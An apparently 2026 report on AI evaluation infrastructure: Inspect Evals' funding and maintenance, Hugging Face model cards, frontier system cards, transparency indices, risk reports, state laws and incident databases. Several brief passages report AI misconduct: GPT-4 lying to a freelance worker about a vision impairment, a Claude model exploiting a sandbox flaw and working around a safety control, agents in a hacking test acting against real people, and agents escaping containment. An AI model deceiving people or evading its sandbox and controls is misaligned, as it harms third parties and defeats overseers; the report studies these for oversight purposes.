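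Tests can break even after they pass these checks. An update to a Hugging Face package stopped some tests from working, and other updates can change a test's results without anyone noticing. Staff at AISI and CAISI told Arcadia about crashes, badly configured tools and undetected cheating. Some users didn't trust the collection's versions and did their own checks, duplicating work that a shared library should have saved them.

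In autumn 2025, Arcadia expected £53,000 from AISI for three months' work. It had asked for enough to employ three full-time staff but could afford only 1.2. It raised another $50,000 from grantmakers, including $10,000 from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. He thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

With the grant, Arcadia had about £90,000 for the three months. At that rate, a year's maintenance would cost £360,000, or about £4,000 for each of the 90 or so tests then in the collection. That is modest for a frontier developer, but few academics have £4,000 a year to maintain a test after publishing the paper.

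On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Authors now keep the code themselves, and Inspect Evals lists where to find it. Most of its quality checks on these outside tests inform users but do not block submissions.

By November, Generality Labs, a London non-profit, was maintaining the collection. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) states that only contributors approved in advance may propose code changes. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs as evidence.

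These restrictions make sense for a small team, which would otherwise have to review all outside contributors' code and then maintain it indefinitely. But under the register, the tests' authors are responsible for maintenance, and Arcadia had warned that researchers have too little incentive to do careful quality checks. So the list may keep growing while more of its tests stop working.

### Why Inspect spread

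The paid engineering team is the best-supported reason for Inspect's adoption. Apollo worried about giving up control, but the team's speed and attention changed its mind. EleutherAI's harness spread without government engineers, but an organisation that tests agents has more to lose if nobody promptly fixes a faulty sandbox.

AISI also needed Inspect to test new frontier models, so it had good reason to find faults and pay for repairs whether or not anyone else used the program. This partly solves the public-good problem, since AISI would have built most of Inspect anyway and giving away a copy costs it very little. Inspect Evals is harder to fund this way, because AISI doesn't need every test that outsiders want, and each one adds maintenance work.

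There is less evidence that companies and researchers chose Inspect because its owner was neutral. Apollo didn't list government ownership among its reasons, but Anthropic's decision to give Petri away suggests that companies value independence in a testing tool. AISI's access to the labs may also have helped Inspect's adoption, since a developer whose tests are in Inspect's format can easily exchange them with AISI. However, neither xAI nor Anthropic has given that as its reason.

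### One budget and shared mistakes

Inspect's users depend heavily on AISI's budget. If the government cut it, the code would remain free, but users could lose the prompt fixes that persuaded Apollo to switch. Meridian Labs now develops Inspect jointly with AISI, which spreads the risk between two organisations. The partnership does less to reduce the reliance on a few people, since Allaire founded Meridian and PyPI, the Python package index, lists 15 projects under his account.

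Shared software can also spread mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warn about "evaluation monocultures", in which everyone uses the same tests and misses the same things. For instance, an error in Inspect Evals' version of Cybench could have passed into CAISI's version. If the British and American institutes then got the same wrong result, their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Models might also learn to recognise Inspect's usual tools and prompts as signs of a test. Anthropic has already found that models can often tell when a scenario is artificial.

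Evaluation practices can spread the same way code does. In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's hacking tests took unsanctioned and potentially harmful actions aimed at real people and organisations, although AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* described the test's settings, including open internet access, as common practice in frontier AI evaluations.

Governments should pay a second team to independently write its own version of the few tests that could decide whether a dangerous model is released. This would give up some of the savings from sharing tests, but two versions with separate code are much less likely to contain the same mistake.

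## Model cards on Hugging Face

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases a model should publish a one- or two-page record of what it is for and which people it works badly for, because benchmark scores don't include this information. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. At the time, released models came with little documentation of this kind, and faults tended to emerge only after people had started using them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many mistakes with darker-skinned women.

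The proposed card has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance (such as lighting or a person's age), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and remaining caveats. The results section is the most demanding for developers, who have to report scores separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups.

Suppose a developer tests a face detector on 400 photographs, 100 each of lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women. It misses two faces in each of the first three groups and 30 in the last. The error rate is 9% overall, 16% for women and 16% for darker-skinned people. The 30% error rate for darker-skinned women is visible only when the results are broken down by gender and skin tone together.

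Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards strictly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as well.

### The card as a front page

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with a record of changes. The site displays the repository's README.md file as the model's landing page and labels it "Model card". A repository without this file has a blank landing page (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*).

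The file can begin with a machine-readable header, which may list the licence, languages and training datasets. The site turns many of these entries into search tags, so a developer can filter for French models with a permissive licence. These fields have reached the relied-on level because strangers use them to decide which models to consider.

Hugging Face supplies a template for the ordinary text below the header. Its guidance divides the writing among a developer, a "sociotechnical expert" and a manager. But individual accounts uploaded nearly nine in ten of the ready-to-use models that Chakraborti and colleagues counted, so one hobbyist usually has to fill all three roles. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) reported in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that Hugging Face did not check a card's content when someone published a model.

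Uploaders often leave the metadata header of a model card incomplete. Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues, in *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research*, counted more than 1.4 million models by March 2025. At most about a third stated a licence, and very few named their datasets. Nearly half showed no downloads, so perhaps many owners never expected anyone to view their pages.

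### The sections people fill in

Liang and colleagues analysed the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022, when more than half of the site's models had no card. They used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
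| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

An uploader already has the training details and can paste them in. A citation brings the authors credit, which may be why two-thirds of the top 100 included one. A section on limitations takes more thought and may discourage users. Hugging Face's user study found that people struggled most with the limitations and uses sections. A hobbyist may not know how a model performs for different groups and may lack suitable data to find out.

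Cards that included an evaluation tended to give one score for a whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to change. Bhat and colleagues read 132 documents by hand, including cards from companies and from the code-sharing site GitHub. Fewer than 10% gave any concrete measurement of an ethical problem. Of the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample, only one discussed ethics or bias.

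In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, and roughly 60% mentioned uses to avoid. Those rates are probably high because of which cards the researchers picked, since much larger samples from 2024 had far lower rates.

### Headings with nothing under them

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%. In 52,983 of those, the uploader had left the template's request for information in place. They also analysed the cards from 2022, so their counts show how the content changed.

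| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 74,970 | 765,973 |
| Cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards that describe a risk | 4,179 (13% of cards) | 9,668 (2%) |
| Cards with risk text not copied from another card | 322 (1.0%) | 2,672 (0.6%) |

Rao and colleagues emphasise a modest fall in the share of cards with a risk section, from 17% to 14%, but the fall in actual content was much steeper. Chakraborti and colleagues reached nearly the same figure for mid-2024 using a different method. Of 456,545 ready-to-use models, 21.6% had a heading about risks, but only 2.2% had a risk section after the researchers excluded empty and automatically generated ones.

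The number of cards describing a risk more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold, and software helped produce many of them. Some training tools create a card for each new model, with "More information needed" under the template's headings.

Many other cards describe models that people made by modifying an existing one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that the original model's card is, on average, about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models have a card containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A short card can be adequate if someone has only compressed a model and links to the original documentation. But if someone has retrained the model on medical notes, for example, the original warnings may no longer apply.

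Developers who wrote about risks mostly described bias (44% of mentions) and technical failings (37%). Only 4% of mentions concerned malicious use, which accounted for 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database. That database draws on news reports, which probably favour dramatic frauds, but the gap is large. One video generator's card listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk without mentioning that scammers could use them.

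The newest large count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), shows the same gaps. It covered only models with more than 100 downloads, but information about limitations, safety risks and environmental impact was still sparse or missing in its software-generated inventories. The software may have overlooked some warnings written in ordinary prose, so a patient reader might find information that the inventories lack.

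### Whether a better card brings more users

If good cards attracted users, uploaders would have a selfish reason to write them. Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed cards attract users by adding them to 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote the cards, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

The researchers compared each model's downloads in the three weeks before and after the card change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Subtracting the second group's change in downloads from the first group's should remove the effects of anything site-wide, such as a general rise in traffic.

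The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so that batch showed no benefit. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving, on 24 November, may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday also fell within three weeks of the second upload, and the comparison models went through it too. The study doesn't describe choosing at random which models received cards, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. With only 16 models, a few that happened to become popular could account for much of the 29%. Many downloads are also made by scripts that don't read the card.

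Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found a link between documentation and popularity in a much larger sample. From the 2.67 million models on the site at the end of February 2026, they selected 66,909 that were at least 180 days old, reasonably large and liked by at least two users. The most popular tenth had longer cards than the bottom 80%, with more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. Popularity could easily be the cause of the better documentation rather than the result, since a team with a popular model has more reason to improve its card and more users asking questions.

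Even if longer cards attract users, the code examples in them may be the reason. In that case, an uploader who wanted more downloads would add another example and still leave out the risks.

### Evaluation, rank and candour

Chakraborti and colleagues also asked whether developers who report test results are more open about risks. The abstract of their study mentions 7,903 projects, but the analysis covers about 7,093 with public information on model size and training data. The odds that a card covered risks were about two and a half times as high if it also reported an evaluation. For example, if 6% of cards without an evaluation covered risks, about 14% of otherwise similar cards with one would.

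The opposite pattern appeared among 789 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where models with accuracy one standard deviation higher had about 53% lower odds of documenting risks, after adjusting for model size, team size and other factors. Both results are correlations. The first may simply reflect that conscientious people fill in more of the template. The second fits the incentives of a ranking that rewarded accuracy but not disclosing risks.

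### Dataset cards

Hugging Face has similar cards for the datasets that people use to train and test models. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the site in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of the files were empty. The 30.9% of datasets with some documentation accounted for 95% of downloads.

Among the 100 most-downloaded datasets with documentation, 86% of the cards had something in all five recommended sections, but the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of their text.

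### Prompts, automatic text and required fields

Hugging Face prompts developers to document their models with a template and a "Model card" label, but evidence from Bhat and colleagues suggests these prompts were weak. The site's cards contained about as much information as ordinary GitHub documentation that never mentioned model cards. Cards from developers who had chosen to use the format on GitHub, and from companies that published their own, were generally more informative.

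Bhat and colleagues thought prompts would work better while people were still building a model. They made DocML, an add-on for the notebooks where data scientists write code. It shows the model card's sections beside the code, explains each one, links to good examples, and flags empty sections before the user exports the card.

They then randomly divided 16 people into two groups and asked them to improve a model and its faulty card. Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the eight without it did. That is encouraging, but if the same three people would have written about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all of them would be put in the DocML group. The tool didn't help people correct the errors that the researchers had planted in the card. The group with it fixed nine, and the group without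 it fixed ten.

Each task took about 20 minutes, and the researchers had just told both groups about model cards. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study such prompts, because people at work can ignore them for months. Hugging Face could run a much better experiment by showing different upload forms to thousands of randomly chosen users and reading what they wrote.

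Filling in model cards automatically works best for facts that software can measure. In 2022, most environmental sections came from tools that recorded a model's carbon emissions during training, so the uploader got a real figure without extra work.

Language models can now draft the rest. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a system that writes cards from a model's research paper and technical files, though many models have no paper. *RiskRAG* (2025) presents a tool that draws on other cards and past incidents to suggest risks and ways to reduce them. Developers who helped design it said they usually concentrated on technical details and often overlooked risks, and they found the suggestions useful. Such a tool can remind a developer that speech recognition often fails on unfamiliar accents, but it can't determine whether a particular model does. Unedited drafts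 would also add to the many generic warnings already on the site.

The case for required fields is even weaker. In the inventories Erfan and colleagues generated, every required field was complete, but those fields hold only the basic structure needed to identify a model. The untouched templates and thin dataset sections suggest that if Hugging Face required everyone to write about limitations, many people would paste in a sentence and write nothing more.

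A better requirement would be a short declaration of whether anyone has tested the model for bias or misuse, with a link to any results. "Not tested" takes a second to select and is more useful to a reader than a copied paragraph. Hugging Face could ask for fuller answers once a model or dataset becomes popular. Its staff could read those answers themselves, since 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all dataset downloads in 2023.

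## System cards at the frontier developers

A system card covers both a model and the product built around it, including filters, usage rules and limits on access. System cards are now much longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind for model cards. Anthropic's card from September 2026 is more than 200 pages long.

### From two pages to two hundred

OpenAI published one of the first system cards in April 2022, for its image generator DALL·E 2. The card described how people might misuse the generator, for instance to harass someone, and how OpenAI had tried to prevent this by filtering the training pictures and users' prompts. The card for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about 60 pages long and drew on tests by more than 50 outside experts. In one test, run by the group that later became METR, GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out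 bots, and told a worker on a freelancing site that it had a vision impairment.

OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-4's risks than it had for earlier models but less about how it built the model. It withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. Other developers had similar gaps. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard from Stanford University and its partners, covered ten developers. On average, these developers met 62% of its criteria on what their models could do, but only 20% of those on training data and 17% of those on computing power.

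The cards now appear every few weeks. In 2026, OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* for a follow-up model on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November.

### Inside one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company sells with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and offers Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and hacking, to vetted organisations.

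| Part of the card | Pages | One of its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | The model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one |
| Hacking | 14 | It is the most capable model Anthropic had released |
| Harmful requests | 18 | It handles single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models |
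| Safety as an agent | 13 | It refuses malicious coding tasks about as often as they do |
| Alignment, or whether it behaves as intended | 49 | It is less honest under pressure than they are |
| Welfare of the model itself | 27 | It expresses distress during training slightly less often than other recent models |
| Capabilities | 40 | It matches or beats its predecessor on coding agent tests at about half the cost |

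Anthropic included other unflattering findings. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic's own monitoring found rare cases, fewer than one in 10,000, in which the model worked around a safety control to finish a task. The company also raised its rating of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

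Anthropic's system card covers a long list of tests, but Anthropic ran most of them itself and chose which results to put in the summary.

The documents contain the kind of mistakes that come from writing quickly. One day after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, the company removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. In June it made similar corrections to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publication, including to several charts labelled with the wrong model's name. The company listed these corrections with their dates, which is still better than editing the documents silently.

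### Who uses the cards

The most visible readers are specialists and commentators. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) reviewed the biology tests in OpenAI's November card and found several he hadn't seen before. In one, a model must predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews nearly every major card, disputed Anthropic's account of how much its newest model speeds up research.

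Even these readers skim the cards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the 319-page June card, passes quickly over whatever had changed little since the previous three cards. A customer deciding whether to put the model in a hospital's booking system is unlikely to read more than the summary.

The testing behind a system card can change a product before the card is published. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, 22 days before its release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI uses two layers of protection, the model's own refusals and separate filters around it. With the filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. The filters had blocked the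 requests throughout, so the public was never exposed to the weakness, but the early version's refusals would have given little protection if the filters had failed.

On this report's four-level scale, system cards are on by default at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI relied on SecureBio's test when it changed the model. There is much less evidence that anyone outside the companies has made a decision based on a published card.

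### Four releases in 2025

Until 2026 no US law required system cards, and in the spring and summer of 2025 four large developers released important models without a full one.

| Model | Release | What the developer published | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | A short card three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April | A model card, but no longer technical report | – |
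| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | A card six weeks later | – |

Google's explanation is weak, because the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro while it was "experimental". Google and other companies had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on the safety of their models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise, which Google denied.

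OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, because it was mainly a coding model for developers and OpenAI had already published cards for more capable models. But OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier models, and GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its earlier models that had come with a card. The addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra is a sensible way to handle such releases, since the company can report what has changed without writing another few hundred pages.

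xAI had apparently done some of the work. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but at first it didn't publish the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. xAI has since published cards, including one for Grok 4.20 in 2026.

Anyone can download Llama 4 and test it, so outsiders need Meta's own report less than they would for a closed model. But the model files don't show what Meta tested before release or which risks it decided to accept. Meta took part in an outside review in early 2026, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger that AI agents working inside these companies could escape the companies' control.

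### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, from the sources of its training data to how people use the model. A team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton designed it. The highest scores in the first edition, in 2023, were only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

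| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| **Average of all companies scored** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December and apparently the newest edition, presents the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 as a reversal of earlier progress. Much of the fall comes from changes in which companies were scored. Five fairly open developers left, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. For the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from 55 to 49. Part of that smaller drop reflects a stricter test, because the researchers also replaced some indicators and made others harder.

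Seven of the nine did lose points, though. Meta's score halved, and OpenAI's fell by 14.

A company's score also depends on how much it cooperates. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that prepared their own reports for the 2025 edition, with an average score of 54, and six whose reports the researchers had to prepare, with an average of 25. Anthropic was in the second group but scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which prepared their own reports.

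The index is a poor measure of a system card's quality because most of its points are for other matters, such as data, labour and energy. OpenAI scored 35 for o3, even though the model came with a detailed card. A company can publish hundreds of pages about safety tests and still disclose almost nothing about how it made the model.

### Why companies published before they had to

The five large companies in the industry's Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. The index's researchers infer that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little reward for a high one. The four lapses are consistent with this inference. Google and xAI each produced a missing report within weeks of a rival's staff or a journalist pointing it out, but the first versions had little detail.

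Developers probably publish system cards mainly because their rivals do. Once OpenAI and Anthropic published a card with every major model, a company that didn't publish one looked as if it had something to hide, and reporters could easily write about it. This pressure does much less to improve the cards' quality, because a missing test is harder to notice than a missing card.

Business customers seem to push companies harder to disclose, though they want a different kind of disclosure. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in 2025, all sell mainly to companies, whose lawyers and security staff ask where the training data came from. Midjourney, which sells image generation largely to individuals, scored 14. Such a small sample makes it hard to separate customers' demands from a company's own preferences. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that what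 a company publishes depends mostly on how much it chooses to care about transparency.

Many of the staff who write the cards took their jobs to work on safety. They can also quit and explain why, as the person who led this work at OpenAI did in October 2026.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover models it uses internally as well as those it sells. The August 2026 report contains damaging admissions. One is that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that the company disclosed information it didn't have to, on the assumption that it wasn't leaving out the worst.

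Anthropic's public report was less informative than the private version about an important number, the factor by which AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2".

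*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report's data that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, but the margin of error is too large to be confident that the true figure is below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

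In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Earlier that week, Cotra notes, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

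The conclusion of Anthropic's earlier report, from February, had rested on even weaker evidence, mainly a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the reliance on a survey because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic staff illustrated the problem in informal polls in October, when they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their jobs, whereas METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

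A card tied to a product launch can also miss what is happening inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a recent Anthropic card put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. Adding newer internal models to the same calculation raised it to about 1.9.

### What an outside reviewer can show

METR spent eleven weeks on its main study, with access to Anthropic's staff, internal measurements from training, and unreleased models' test scores. METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

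The reason is believable, because OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory would value a description of what made Anthropic's research faster. Anthropic also let METR state that evidence had been redacted and where this mattered. The public still has to take METR's word for the result, much as it previously had to take Anthropic's, but this is an improvement because METR had less reason to slant the result.

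The terms for such reviews are changing quickly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published two weeks earlier, METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but a reviewer who knows that the client can block publication may still choose gentler words, and readers cannot tell whether that happened.

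### The resignation of OpenAI's lead author

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken" and that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to the company's habit of releasing products, then looking for problems and fixing them. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems get more capable. He wanted laboratories to have the layered protections of a nuclear power plant or a busy airport.

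OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and some recent evidence supports this. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), OpenAI had cancelled a model in the preceding weeks because of problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models.

Robinson's complaint implies that a company can publish accurate reports and still be careless. For anyone who relies on system cards, that is more troubling than a claim that the reports were false, which he doesn't make in any published account. A card describes what the testers found in the time they had. Readers can't learn from it whether that was enough time, or whether anyone would have delayed the launch if the testers had asked for more.

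### Publication becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, made much of this practice a legal requirement in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from the code on marking AI content.

| Rule | Main documents | Who sees them | Outside checks |
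|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The public | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used them |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework | The public | No annual audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework | The public | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code | A documentation form; for the riskiest models, also a safety framework and report | Mainly regulators and companies that build on the model | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

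Under California's SB 53, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a frontier model. The law names system cards as one place for this summary, so companies that already published good cards had little to change. Anthropic now has a single compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU code.

The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, rather than leaving the definition to the company. OpenAI couldn't exclude a future model like GPT-4.1 simply by saying it isn't a frontier model. But developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often won't be able to check whether a model exceeds the threshold.

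The EU's form covers much of what system cards leave out, including the model's size, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. Companies give this information to regulators on request and some of it to businesses that build on the model, but they don't have to publish it. The form will therefore be of little direct help to researchers who want to fill the gaps that the Transparency Index found. Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

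As of early December 2026, no regulator seems to have published an assessment of how well companies meet these duties. An early dispute in California suggests what such an assessment might involve. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had a high degree of autonomy, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can word them vaguely, which now carries less legal risk than making precise commitments.

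SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A court would have to decide whether "not yet by a factor of 2" is misleading, and Anthropic could point out that METR agreed with its overall verdict. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

Illinois's audits could settle more of these disputes than any publication rule, if the auditors get the kind of access METR had. They will need to see the private version of a risk report and the data behind it. They should also have the right to publish their conclusions without the company's permission, a right METR didn't have in October.

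## Incident databases and incident reporting

System cards mostly describe what testers found before a launch, while incident databases cover what goes wrong afterwards. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the AI researcher Sean McGregor began in late 2018 as a spreadsheet. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says he modeled it on how the aviation and nuclear power industries systematically study their failures. AI companies had no shared record of theirs and kept repeating the same mistakes.

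In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recounts why he chose the word "incident" for what he was collecting. "Accident" would have left out deliberate harm, and a "vulnerability" is a weakness rather than an event. The non-profit Partnership on AI backed his project, the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

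### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news article, through a form on the AI Incident Database's website. An editor then checks whether it describes an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the working definition, which covers alleged harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. It also includes near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. If a danger has not yet led to an event, the editors file it separately as an "issue".

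Next, the editor decides whether the article concerns a new incident or one already in the database, and records who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Researchers can also classify the incident in more detail. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones. Another covers what the system was for, how it worked and what probably went wrong technically. In 2024, each scheme had been applied to only about 200 of the more than 750 incidents in the database.

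Incident 597 concerns AI-generated fake nude images of female students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. In October 2023 the school learned that the images had circulated among the students' classmates during the summer. The entry collects local news, opinion pieces and a letter from one parent to the others. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used these reports to reconstruct what followed. Parents organised meetings and demanded lessons on the misuse of AI, the principal promised to raise awareness, and the police opened an investigation but recovered no images. British newspapers reported the story after the local council acknowledged it.

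This entry is more useful to legislators, who could learn a lot from it about what victims lacked, than to engineers. The database lists neither a developer nor a deployer for incidents of this kind, so nobody can tell which program's safeguards failed.

Other cases are harder to group. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits, and many children went into foster care. The editors could treat this as one incident or as thousands, and it has no clear start or end. A chatbot used by millions can also make the same mistake thousands of times. The editors proposed calling such repeats "variants" of a known incident, but the number of incidents still depends partly on how they separate one from another.

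Two other collections also record AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories and explain why it labels each one an incident or a hazard. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) has an AI-written summary and a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is more like McGregor's database, with public submissions and human editors. Automation should let the OECD process more stories, but human editors are probably better at noticing when two articles describe the same event. All three collections depend on reports that someone has already published.

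### What a rising count means

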